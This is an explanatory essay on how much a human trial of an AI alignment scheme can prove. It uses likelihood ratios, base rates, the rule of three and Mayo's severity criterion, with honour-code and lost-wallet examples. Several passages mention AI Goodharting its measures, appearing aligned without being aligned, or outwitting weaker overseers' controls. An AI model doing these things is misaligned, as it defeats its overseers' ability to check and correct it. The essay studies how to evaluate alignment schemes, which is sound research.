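# What a human trial of an alignment scheme proves: a likelihood-ratio analysis

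## Why test an alignment scheme on people?

An alignment scheme is a procedure meant to make an agent reliably act as its overseers intend. AI safety researchers usually design these schemes for AI systems, but many would make just as much sense applied to people, because they amount to things like rewarding good conduct or teaching a moral code. In a human trial, real or imagined, someone applies the scheme to people and observes how they behave. Even if they behave well, the scheme may have contributed little, because people often behave well without one. The difficulty in interpreting any human trial is working out how much the scheme contributed.

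### The alignment problem in brief

The alignment problem, roughly as the psychologist Alison Gopnik puts it in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, is how engineers could make sure that a fully intelligent robot, acting in the world to reach its goals, wanted what they wanted. They can fail in two ways. They may specify a goal that differs from what they really want, which researchers call outer misalignment. Or they may specify the right goal but train a system that has a different one, which is inner misalignment.

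Outer misalignment has long occurred among people. In French colonial Hanoi, a program to exterminate rats paid a bounty for each rat tail, and rat catchers began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Gordon Seidoh Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, uses the story to illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of success stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Writers on AI safety call it "Goodharting" when an agent pursues the measure at the expense of the thing measured.

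The same paper explains why misplaced trust in a scheme is so dangerous. Worley expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the broad competence of a human mind, to turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between. Wrongly rejecting a working scheme delays the benefits, while wrongly accepting a broken one may help cause the catastrophe. He therefore argues that the field should tolerate more wrongful rejections to reduce wrongful acceptances. One can accept this advice while doubting that the outcomes split so neatly. It applies directly to human trials, because a trial that almost any scheme could pass is likely to produce wrongful acceptances.

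Some alignment schemes apply to only one design of AI. For example, a method that adjusts the weights in a neural network can't be used on a person or on a machine built on other principles. Other schemes are supposed to work on any intelligent agent. In his paper, Worley makes a related distinction between methods that act only on an AI's algorithms and behaviour and "philosophical" methods, which engage with its values and its understanding of the world and so need it to have a mind. He recommends that researchers plan for AI with a mind, because overseers who keep selecting for what looks aligned will get AI that only looks aligned. It isn't obvious that philosophical methods avoid this problem, since overseers would still have to judge by appearances whether the teaching had worked. Still, a person has values, an understanding of the world and behaviour for philosophical and behavioural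 methods to act on, but almost nothing that an algorithmic method could change.

### Worley's argument

The argument for using people as test subjects comes from a thread on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI safety. The thread dates from June 2024 at the latest, and probably from no earlier than 2022, since the opening post treats the success of large language models as a recent shock. That post, *Why not spend more time looking at human alignment?*, came from a parent who thought that AI researchers were neglecting child psychology. Nobody knows which kind of model will lead to AGI, the questioner pointed out, and a solution that suits one kind may not suit another. Parents, meanwhile, have always trained general intelligences, and most of the big problems get resolved by adulthood. Some don't, and now and then the result is an elected leader with the means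 to destroy humanity and the personality to use them. Why not look at what goes right and wrong there, and see what carries over? (The forum also has a tag called *Human Alignment*, which covers a different subject, the prospect of humanity as a whole cooperating to everyone's benefit.)

The questioner wanted to study people as a model of how minds become aligned or misaligned. In his answer, Worley, who writes on epistemology and founded a small AI safety institute that is now dormant, proposed using people to check alignment schemes instead. He wanted schemes that work regardless of how the agent is designed, and he saw little need to worry about analogies between human psychology and AI.

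Worley argued that people are general intelligences, if only minimally so, and weaker optimisers than a powerful AI would be. They are worse at finding the actions that best serve their goals, including actions that exploit loopholes. A scheme that could hold a powerful AI to its overseers' intentions should therefore be able to hold a person to them, so it is reasonable to ask whether any scheme proposed for agents in general would align a human being. Worley added that nobody had yet solved that problem, and that getting people to settle on the right behaviour without Goodharting would be a step towards a scheme for far stronger optimisers.

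Worley made one exception, for plans to build an AI whose architecture guarantees its alignment, and these have no counterpart in people. He also allowed that a good scheme might correctly show that a particular agent cannot be aligned, which he counted as worth knowing in advance. So a scheme can work on humans without aligning every subject. This allowance needs a limit, because a scheme that rejected everyone would be useless, even though it would never lead us to trust the wrong person.

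The step from strong optimisers to weak ones deserves more suspicion than the thread gave it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes robustness to scaling up, where a system still behaves well as it gets better at optimising, from robustness to scaling down, where it still works when made less powerful. Worley's argument requires schemes to be robust to scaling down, and not all of them will be. For example, a scheme might tell the agent to work out exactly what its overseers would approve of on full reflection, and to do that. An agent able to work this out exactly might behave perfectly, but a person would have to guess, and might guess badly. Such a scheme could fail on people because they are weak optimisers, yet succeed with a machine. *Embedded Agency* does not treat a failure to scale down as fatal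 to a proposal, but anyone who relies on such a proposal needs strong reason to think that the agent is at the right scale. Worley's argument therefore applies with more force to those who claim that their scheme works at every scale, or at least at the human one, than to everyone else.

### Objections about time and ethics

The questioner was not persuaded, and replied that aligning human beings takes a long time, so there may not be time to try every proposed scheme on people before somebody builds a dangerous AGI. The questioner also mentioned ethical problems but did not specify them.

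The strength of the first objection depends on the scheme. If the scheme resembles an upbringing, a trial might take eighteen years, and the objection is decisive. If it is a set of rules for arguing in front of a judge, a trial might take an afternoon. But good behaviour in a trial that short is evidence only about behaviour over similarly short periods, and the worry about powerful AI is largely about what it will do later, when it has more to gain.

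The ethical objection is more serious than the thread suggests, because it limits how severe a trial can be. The most informative test of a scheme would give a selfish or hostile person real power over others and see whether the scheme held. No ethics board would approve it. Researchers can offer their subjects small sums of money and chances to tell small lies, so the trials they can run are mostly mild ones, in which most people behave decently anyway.

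The questioner also raised a difference that favours AI. Developers can inspect a model's weights and internal activity, even if what they find is hard to interpret. Nobody can do this with a person, and the questioner took that to be why human societies need courts, police and intelligence services as well as parenting and schools. If so, a scheme that depends on reading the agent's internal state cannot be tested on people, and the lack of a human trial should not count against it.

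### Real trials and imagined ones

A thought experiment avoids both the delay and the ethical problems of a real trial. Anyone who reads a description of a scheme can ask whether it would work on them, which amounts to a free human trial with one imaginary subject. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer goes further in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, casting humanity as the superintelligence and putting ants in the position that people would occupy. He focuses on how difficult it is to give sensible instructions to something far more intelligent than oneself, and deliberately sets aside whether it would want to follow them.

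In *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, Elliot Callender (2026) argues that alignment is difficult because the overseers are weaker optimisers than the thing they are trying to steer, so it finds a way round their controls. When psychologists test a scheme on students, the overseers and the subjects are about equally clever, so the test lacks the feature that makes the problem hard. An imagined trial in which ants oversee humans can include that gap in ability.

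An imagined trial cannot surprise anyone about how people behave, because its result comes from the beliefs of the person imagining it. If I wrongly expect most people to steal from an unwatched till, I will imagine an honesty scheme greatly reducing theft. Thought experiments are good for exposing a flaw in a scheme, since one convincing story about how a person would get round it may be enough. They are poor evidence that a scheme works, because that depends on how often people behave in particular ways, which someone has to count.

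### What "success" has to specify

Suppose a university asks its students to sign an honour code, a pledge not to cheat, and then removes the supervisors from its exam rooms. Nobody can say whether this scheme works without specifying the task, because a student might be honest in a three-hour exam taken alone but cheat on an essay written at home over a fortnight. The temptation has to be specified too, because hardly anybody cheats on a practice quiz that carries no marks. That means stating what the student stands to gain by cheating and how likely it is that anyone would find out.

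The university must also decide which behaviour to count. It might count only copying as a violation, or it might also count failing to report a friend who copies, which makes the standard much harder to meet. Either way, it can only count what it can detect, so cheating that nobody notices will be recorded as honesty. Finally, it must choose a period, because a pledge signed on Monday may well be fresh in students' minds at Tuesday's exam but forgotten by their final year. A subject succeeds, then, if they behave as the overseers intend in a stated task, under a stated temptation and over a stated period, judged by the behaviour counted. The trial's success rate is the share of subjects who succeed.

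*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar demand for AI, based on a formal argument. Anyone who claims that a general AI system is aligned must name the distribution of tasks, the kinds of change in those tasks that the claim is supposed to survive, and the resources available to the system. The paper holds that the claim is not well posed without these, citing two theorems according to which arbitrarily small shifts in the mix of tasks may break a system's robustness or its adherence to constraints. The theorems leave open how often such shifts do harm in practice. Reports of human trials could usefully name the kinds of change their findings are supposed to survive, too. A university that finds its students honest in unsupervised exams should say under what other conditions it expects the finding to hold, including whether it would hold if the exam decided who got into medical school.

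### Passing without the scheme's help

Worley argues that a scheme that works on every intelligent agent must work on people, so a scheme that fails on people does not work on every agent. Success on people doesn't show that the scheme works on every agent. A good outcome in a human trial may not even show that the scheme works on people, because they might have reached the same outcome without it.

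The most important case here is the false pass, a success that would have happened without the scheme or that depended on values the subjects already shared with the overseers. As an invented example, suppose 100 students sign an honour code and 95 of them do not cheat, but 94 of those 95 would have been honest without it. The code then accounts for one honest paper, and the other 94 are false passes.

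The second half of that definition covers a scheme that works only because its subjects already hold the right values. Signing the code may make students more honest by reminding them, at the right moment, that they think cheating is wrong. That reminder would have no effect on a student who sees no harm in cheating, let alone on a machine that has never cared about honesty. This hardly matters for a university, since most of its students do care. But for someone who hopes to use the scheme on any agent, such a success is a false pass, even though the students did become more honest.

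Parents are an extreme case. In *What can we learn from parent-child-alignment for AI?*, Karl von Wendt (2025) writes that he would favor his children in most conflicts between their interests and his own. He suggests that evolution has found a solution to the alignment problem for this one relationship, though many cases of neglect and abuse show that it is not fail-safe. If researchers used parents and their own children to test a scheme for making one agent look after another, most of the parents would pass, but they would also have passed if the scheme did nothing.

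Claims about whole societies are open to the same doubt. The questioner on LessWrong thought that upbringing and schooling, backed by the criminal justice system, keep order a lot better than mob justice used to. That may be true, but wealth and much else changed over the same centuries, so we can't tell from the comparison which change improved order. Worley himself had written in the thread that human alignment was unsolved, but he was more hopeful in a later comment, collected in *All of Gordon Seidoh Worley's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that people align one another to moral systems all the time, if imperfectly, and that some people turn out very virtuous. Both remarks can be true, since a method may work often without working reliably. But as evidence for moral teaching, the virtuous people have the same weakness as the dean's 95 honest students. Some of them would presumably have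 been kind and honest under any teaching, or none, and we can't tell how many from their virtue alone.

No one can tell from a single honest exam paper whether the pledge had any effect. A larger trial doesn't show this either if it reports only the number of honest papers, because we also need to know how many there would have been without the pledge. The likelihood ratio uses that figure by comparing the chance of a result if the scheme works with its chance if the scheme does nothing.

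## How much can a success prove?

Suppose one student signs the honour code, sits an unsupervised exam and doesn't cheat. For now, assume that either the code works or it is inert, meaning that it changes nothing about how its subjects behave. Write W for "the code works", I for "the code is inert" and S for the honest paper, the success. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives the probability of each possibility after the success:

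P(W | S) = P(S | W) × P(W) / P(S)

P(I | S) = P(S | I) × P(I) / P(S)

The upright bar means "given", so P(S | W) is the probability of an honest paper given that the code works. The overall probability of an honest paper, P(S), is a nuisance to work out, but it appears in both lines and cancels when we divide the first by the second:

P(W | S) / P(I | S) = [P(S | W) / P(S | I)] × [P(W) / P(I)]

The last bracket is the odds, before anyone saw the result, that the code works. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

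The denominator of the likelihood ratio, P(S | I), is the base rate b, the probability that a subject behaves well in this task without the scheme. The numerator is also a probability, so it can't be more than 1, and a success can't multiply the odds by more than 1/b. The ratio reaches 1/b only if a working scheme never fails. If a working scheme succeeds 97% of the time, the ratio is 0.97/b.

For a scheme that never fails if it works, and that had a 10% chance of working beforehand, one success has these effects:

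| Base rate, b | Likelihood ratio, 1/b | Probability that the scheme works, after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18.2% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 35.7% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 69% |

If 95% of students would have been honest anyway, a successful trial raises the probability that the scheme works from 10% to only about 10.5%. Raising it to 69% with a single subject would require a task in which nineteen out of twenty people misbehave when left alone. A strong theory behind the scheme may justify a higher starting probability, but it doesn't increase the maximum strength of the evidence a success can provide.

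### Turing's decibans

The measure comes from wartime codebreaking, where Alan Turing used it in 1941 and called it the factor in favour of a hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with him, recalls in *Weight of Evidence* telling Turing that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) gave the intuitive notion of weighing evidence a simple numerical form by using the logarithm of the odds. The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of the factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added together.

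Turing measured weight of evidence in bans. A likelihood ratio of 10 is one ban, or ten decibans. I. J. Good thought that a deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. A ratio of 5/4 is also the most that one success can provide when 80% of people behave well anyway. If the base rate is higher than that, one success is too little evidence for a person to notice, by Good's standard. At a base rate of 95%, it provides less than a quarter of a deciban.

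Statisticians also describe these ratios with labels that go back to the physicist Harold Jeffreys. In the version in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022), a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is "moderate" and 10 to 30 is "strong". One success can't be strong evidence unless the base rate is below 10%. The labels are only conventions, and someone deciding whether to trust a scheme with a dangerous machine might reasonably want much more than "strong" evidence.

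The starting probability is harder to estimate than the ratio. Good notes the same problem in criminal trials: the accused's initial probability of guilt is tiny if we treat them as a random person in the world, but much larger if we treat them as a resident of the village where the crime took place. Similarly, an honour code might look unpromising if we group it with all the alignment schemes ever proposed, but quite promising if we group it with other things that have made students more honest. People who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on how strong the trial's evidence is.

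Turing also proved that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Good illustrates this with a die that might be loaded to give a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, because a fair die gives a six only one time in six. Any other number multiplies the odds by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1.

The same thing happens with an honour code that has no effect but whose supporters claim it never fails. If the base rate of honesty is 95%, about nineteen trials in twenty will multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.05, and about one in twenty will produce a cheat and reduce those odds to zero. A single small trial of a useless scheme will therefore probably be slightly encouraging.

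### Testing more people

Adding subjects strengthens a weak trial, but making cheating more tempting usually helps more. If the subjects are independent, their ratios multiply, so n successes out of n give a ratio of at most 1/bⁿ. At a base rate of 95%, twenty honest students give at most 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8, which would raise a prior probability of 10% to about 24%. Reaching a ratio of 10 takes at least 45 students, and reaching 100 takes at least 90. If the task would tempt half of all people to cheat, seven honest students are enough to pass 100.

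As Good points out, weights of evidence add up in this simple way only if the pieces of evidence are independent under both hypotheses. Here that means that once we know whether the scheme works and what the base rate is, we learn nothing more about one subject from another's behaviour. In a real trial we often would, because the subjects face the same task, often in the same room, under instructions from the same researcher. If the temptation doesn't appeal to one of them, it may well not appeal to any of them.

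Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task tempts nobody, so everyone behaves well with or without the scheme, and a 50% chance that the base rate is 80%. The probability that n people all succeed with an inert scheme is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ. This is always above one half, so the likelihood ratio stays below 2 however many people take part. It is at most 1.11 with one person, 1.51 with five and 1.98 with twenty.

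A researcher who overlooked the shared uncertainty would overestimate the likelihood ratio. On average, each subject has a 90% chance of behaving well without the scheme, so treating 100 subjects as independent gives a ratio of nearly 38,000, when the true figure is just under 2.

We learn a good deal from twenty successes in this example, but mostly about the task. If the scheme had a 10% prior chance of working and never fails when it works, the results raise that probability to about 18%, and they raise the probability that the task tempts nobody from 50% to about 90%. In general, the likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the prior probability that the task tempts nobody, so anyone who claims a ratio of 100 from a trial with no failures must have been at least 99% sure beforehand that the task would tempt someone.

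In other fields, more unanimous results can weaken the evidence, not just stop adding to it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a police line-up with a small chance of being rigged, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. The paper assumes even odds of guilt at the start and, based on experiments with mock crimes, that a witness at a fair line-up picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is rigged, no number of unanimous witnesses can make us 95% sure that the suspect is guilty. Even if only one in ten thousand is rigged, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses are so fallible that ten would hardly ever agree in a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests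 a rigged one.

The paper connects this with an old rule of Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

The same can happen in human trials if a working scheme is good but imperfect. We keep the even chance that the task tempts nobody and the 80% base rate otherwise, but now assume that a working scheme gets 95% of people through a tempting task. The likelihood ratio from an unbroken run of successes then peaks at about 1.44 in the scheme's favour at eleven people, falls to 1.08 by 50 and is practically 1 by 100. Even a working scheme would be unlikely to get a hundred people through a tempting task without a lapse, so the likeliest explanation for such a run is that the task tempted nobody. A few defections would have been stronger evidence for the scheme, since they would have shown that the task could tempt people.

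### When nobody defects

A trial with no defections also doesn't rule out future failures. If each subject independently has a probability q of defecting despite the scheme, the chance that none of n subjects defects is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the defection rate at about 3/n when none of n subjects defects. If none of 100 people defects, the rate could still be about 3%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

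Surgeons needed the same reminder when keyhole surgery was spreading. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to doctors who hear of complication rates of zero or who haven't yet had a disaster of their own. They recommend it for samples of more than 30 patients.

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often people defect under the scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme caused their good behaviour. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. The old agent would also have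 had about a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so even if the new agent were perfectly safe, the likelihood ratio favouring "perfectly safe" over "no safer than the old one" would be only about 1.3.

Bounds other than 1.8% are also defensible. Winkler and colleagues show that the bound depends heavily on what one believed beforehand. Prior distributions commonly used to represent ignorance give upper bounds from nearly zero to 1.8%, and a prior based on the known risk of the old agent gives 0.11%. They recommend stating what one knows and using the whole range of plausible rates, because a deliberately cautious figure can turn out to be incautious when used in a further calculation.

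A cautiously low base rate can easily overstate the evidence from a human trial. Suppose 100 people do a task without the scheme, another 100 do it with the scheme, and nobody in either group defects. By the rule of three, the base rate, meaning the share of people who wouldn't defect even without the scheme, might be as low as 97%. Using 97% gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 21, in favor of the scheme, even though the group with the scheme did no better than the group without it. If we instead treat every base rate as equally likely at first, update on the first 100 people, and average over the updated probabilities, the ratio is just under 2. Even that is an upper limit, because it assumes that a working scheme never fails.

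### How large an effect?

So far, a "working" scheme has mostly meant one that never fails, because that assumption gives the highest ratio. But most people would claim only that an honour code makes students more honest. We can't calculate the probability of twenty honest papers from that claim unless it specifies how much more honest the students become.

The size of the claimed effect matters a great deal. The statistician Richard Royall gave the example of a new medical treatment that succeeds with 9 patients out of 17, where the old treatment succeeds about 20% of the time. As Mayo (2018) relates in *Tour II: Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, this result favours a success rate of 80% over one of 20% by a ratio of 4, but favours 20% over 90% by a ratio of 22. Both 80% and 90% would count as the treatment "working", so whether the result supports that claim over the old 20%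 rate depends on which success rate is meant.

There are two ways to deal with this. One is to claim a particular size in advance, for example that the code raises the honesty rate from 80% to 85%. The other is to average over the possible sizes. You work out how probable the result would be for each size, weight that probability by how plausible the size was beforehand, and add everything up. You then divide this average by the probability of the result under the inert scheme, as before. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, a term that also covers the simple ratios above.

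If all 20 students in a trial are honest and the known base rate is 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 87 for a code that never fails, but only 3.4 for one that raises honesty to 85%. If every rate between 80% and 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor is about 20. Someone who thinks such codes usually have small effects would weight the lower rates more heavily and get a smaller Bayes factor.

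Averaging penalises vague claims. Van Dongen and colleagues imagine a trial of two treatments for traumatised veterans. A vague theory predicts only that the first treatment succeeds less than half the time and the second more than half. A specific theory predicts success rates of 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each theory with a model in which any pair of rates is equally likely, and suppose that a quarter of patients recover on the first treatment and three quarters on the second. With only four patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the specific theory is 4.37. Even with twenty patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the vague theory is just 3.89, because it is also compatible with many other results. The specific theory would have lost support if the data had fallen outside its narrow ranges. The prediction that an alignment scheme "should help" is similarly vague, so a successful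 human trial would support it less than a specific prediction that proved correct.

The drawback is that the answer depends on how one spreads the probability. Suppose that 1,000 students sign the code, that the base rate is 80%, and that 830 are honest. An inert code would do this well only about 1% of the time, so the result would be statistically significant by conventional standards. The likelihood ratio for a code that raises honesty to exactly 83% is about 19. But if one spreads the probability evenly from 80% to 100%, the Bayes factor is a little under 3, because most of those rates would have produced far more than 830 honest students. The result seems to be good evidence for a small effect and strong evidence against the large effects that received most of the probability, though critics regard the lower figure as a defect in Bayes factors. Because a single number for "works" hides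 this, researchers would do better to report the ratio for several stated effect sizes.

### Evidence and severity

The idea that likelihood ratios measure evidence is called the law of likelihood. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the law, which holds that data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. Royall, who became its leading defender, distinguished three questions about an observation: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret it as evidence for one hypothesis against another. The likelihood ratio is an answer only to the last. On this view, an honest exam paper at a base rate of 95% is evidence for the honour code, though hardly any, and whether to believe in the code or adopt it also depends on other things.

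The law has an awkward consequence. If you shuffle an ordinary-looking deck of cards and the top card is the ace of diamonds, the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds is 52 times better supported than the hypothesis that the deck is normal. Any other card would have supported its own trick deck just as well. Royall accepted that the card is evidence for the trick deck, and argued that we remain unconvinced only because we thought such decks very improbable to begin with.

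The same temptation arises on a larger scale in a human trial. Suppose 20 people do a task with a base rate of 50%, and afterwards somebody suggests that the scheme works perfectly on exactly those who passed and corrupts exactly those who didn't. The result was certain if this hypothesis is true and had a chance of less than one in a million if the scheme is inert, so the likelihood ratio is over a million. A hypothesis fitted to any other result would have had the same ratio. Averaging over these hypotheses solves the problem in this example. There is one for each possible pattern of passes and failures, and if we spread the probability evenly over all of them, the Bayes factor is exactly 1.

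Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, thinks this kind of answer misses the point. She objects to hypotheses tailored to the data because the method had no chance of exposing them as false, and calling them improbable doesn't fix that. In *Tour I: Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018) she sets out a minimal requirement of severity: if a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, and had little or no ability to find flaws in it, the result is "bad evidence, no test". The fuller version in Mayo (2025), *Severe Testing*, requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that, with high probability, the hypothesis would have passed less well if it were false.

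The two approaches agree on the simplest human trials. When everyone succeeds, the claim "the scheme raises the success rate" passes with a severity equal to the probability that an inert scheme would have done worse. For n students with a base rate of b, that probability is 1 − bⁿ. At a base rate of 95%, it is 5% for one student and 64% for 20, and it takes 59 students to reach 95%. The same bⁿ sets the ceiling on the likelihood ratio, which is 1/bⁿ. Good noted more generally that a Bayes factor is always smaller than one divided by the probability of a result at least that extreme under the rival hypothesis. The two are equal in the limiting case of a perfect run and a scheme that never fails.

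Likelihood-ratio analysis and Mayo's severity criterion disagree about results that the researcher searched for. Suppose a researcher tries a scheme that has no effect on twenty tasks, each with five new subjects and a base rate of 50%, and publishes only the best result. The chance that at least one task will produce five successes out of five is 47%. A reader who sees only that task will calculate a likelihood ratio of up to 32 in the scheme's favor. Mayo would take the search into account and conclude that the claim had passed with little severity.

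She gives a real example of selection. At Duke University, over 100 patients signed up for trials that used a predictive model to tailor cancer treatment. The model's developers had checked it on only the samples it fitted best, dropping more than half of the originals. When other researchers tested it properly, it predicted no better than chance.

Someone who uses likelihood ratios can reach much the same conclusion about the twenty tasks by describing the evidence accurately. "The best of twenty tasks had five successes" has a 47% chance of being true if the scheme is inert, so the ratio is at most about 2.1. If the researcher publishes all twenty results, the other nineteen go into the calculation as well. But this works only if the reader knows about the search, which the ratio for the published task doesn't reveal, so anyone reading a report of a successful human trial needs to find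 out how many others were run.

The disagreement is sharper over when to stop testing. Under the law of likelihood, a result counts the same whether the researcher planned to test 59 people or kept going until the ratio looked good. Mayo objects that a researcher who tests for long enough is certain to get a statistically significant result eventually, even when there is no effect. How much this matters depends on the hypothesis. If the claim is that the honour code never fails, and the base rate of honesty is 95%, a ratio of 20 requires the first 59 students all to be honest, because a single cheat refutes the claim for good. With an inert code, this would happen less than 5% of the time, however long the researcher kept testing. Mayo accepts that a similar limit holds in general when the choice is between two precise hypotheses fixed in advance, one of which must be true. If the claim is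 instead that the code raises honesty to whatever rate the trial finds, a researcher who keeps testing can eventually reach any ratio.

Van Dongen and colleagues, defending Bayesian statistics, reply that severity belongs in the design of a trial. They say researchers should choose hypotheses that make specific and contrasting predictions, and plan an experiment that will probably produce strong evidence and probably won't mislead. Once the data are in, they argue, the Bayes factor contains all the evidence. Mayo finds this inadequate because readers can't tell from the Bayes factor whether the researcher departed from the plan. The practical implication for human trials is fairly modest. Researchers should fix the claim, the task and the stopping point beforehand, and publish them with the ratio.

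Mayo's other objection, which matters more here, is that a ratio compares two hypotheses that may both be wrong. She borrows an example from van Dongen and colleagues, in which a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives "90% of swans are white" infinitely strong support by comparison. Yet one white swan does very little to show that the figure is 90%. Likewise, Royall's 9 successes out of 17 favour a success rate of 80% over one of 20%, but Mayo calls them terrible evidence that the rate is even as high as 70%.

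Van Dongen and colleagues think Mayo makes too little of the comparison. They use her own example of a water plant where a leak in the cooling system discharges warm water. A hundred readings average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree, and 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. On Mayo's account, the claim that the water is above 153 passes with a severity of only 0.16. Her critics object that the severity would be the same whether the normal temperature was 150 or 100, though if it was 100, a reading of 152 should surely set off the alarm. Mayo answers that such a reading would be overwhelming evidence that the temperature wasn't 100, but still poor evidence that it was above 153. She seems to be right about the evidence, and her critics are right that it might be sensible to sound the alarm anyway. Similarly, showing that an alignment scheme has some effect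 falls far short of showing that it works as well as its inventor hopes.

The rival hypothesis people are most likely to leave out is that an alignment scheme works only on agents who already share some of the overseers' values, as the honour code would if it were merely a reminder. Suppose that a trial on a tempting task, with independent subjects, yields a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for "the code makes these students honest" over "the code is inert". Inertness is then a poor explanation. But if every student already thought cheating was wrong, the result is equally probable whether the code works on anyone or only on such people. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1, and recruiting more students of the same kind won't change it.

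## How often do people behave well without any scheme?

The honour-code examples so far used invented base rates. Economists and psychologists have measured many real ones, mostly by offering people small sums of money to tell a lie that nobody could trace to them. Most of these experiments involved no scheme for making people honest, so they show roughly how honestly people would behave under a scheme that had no effect.

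### Catching a group in a lie

The most widely used experiment comes from the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi. A subject rolls a die in private, writes down the number and gets paid according to what they wrote. Nobody else can tell whether someone who reports the best-paid number is lying or lucky, but the researcher knows roughly how often each number should come up in a large group. If 600 people roll a fair die, about 100 should get a six, so if 200 report one, about 100 have probably lied.

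*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. Some studies used dice and others used coins or coloured balls, so the paper converted every report to a common scale. The report that pays least scores −1, the one that pays most scores +1, and one that pays the average honest earnings scores 0. A group of honest people would average about 0, and a group of people who lied as much as possible would average +1. The actual average was 0.234, which means people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This share hardly changed as the most they could gain rose from a few cents to $50.

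This score measures money rather than people, so it isn't a base rate. With a die, the same average could come from a few people claiming sixes or from many people turning a three into a four. Some people do lie only partially, since subjects reported the second-best outcome too often in almost all the six-outcome experiments. With a coin, if heads wins a prize, tails wins nothing, and nobody lies in order to lose, the only lie is to report tails as heads. A score of 0.234 then means that 61.7% of people report heads. Since about half the group must have tossed tails, 11.7% of the group lied, or 23.4% of those who tossed tails.

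The base rate of honesty is 88% if the people who tossed heads count as having behaved well, and 77% if they are left out. They told the truth, but they had nothing to gain by lying. Either rate is defensible, as long as the rate with the scheme treats these people the same way. The rates for coins and dice below leave out people who won honestly, unless stated otherwise.

Estimates for a group are also noisy. If 100 honest people toss a coin, there is about a 3% chance that at least 60 of them get heads, and a researcher who saw 60 heads would estimate that a fifth of the people who got tails had lied. Asking the same people to report many tosses helps, because someone who claims to win every time is almost certainly lying. Abeler and colleagues show on their paper's website that fewer than one person in twenty does this. If the trial counted only this kind of lying as bad behaviour, the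 base rate of good behaviour would be above 95%.

### Lost wallets and Danish taxes

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), tested people who, unlike laboratory subjects, didn't know they were being studied. In 355 cities across 40 countries, research assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations, handed a wallet to an employee at the counter, said they had found it in the street, and hurried off. Each of the 17,303 wallets was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then recorded whether the employee wrote to the owner within 100 days.

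Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of the wallets with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, $94.15, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. When the researchers collected a subset of the wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money.

The 40% rate is hard to compare with the die-roll results because the two tasks demand different things. A subject with a die only has to write down the number rolled, while an employee with a wallet has to email a stranger. An employee who doesn't bother when the wallet is empty is more lazy than dishonest. Cohn and colleagues think people are more likely to return a wallet with money in it partly because keeping it would make them feel like thieves. People they surveyed said that failing to return a fuller wallet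 would feel more like stealing. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that the experiment may also have encouraged honesty a little, because the employee had just seen the assistant apparently do the honest thing and may have followed the example.

Most people failed to predict these results. The researchers asked 299 members of the public to guess the American rates, and their average guesses were 73% for no money, 65% for $13.45 and 55% for $94.15. A group of 279 leading academic economists did somewhat better, guessing 69%, 69% and 66%. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that the rate would rise with the money. This suggests that imagined human trials, which rely on the same kind of guess, may be unreliable.

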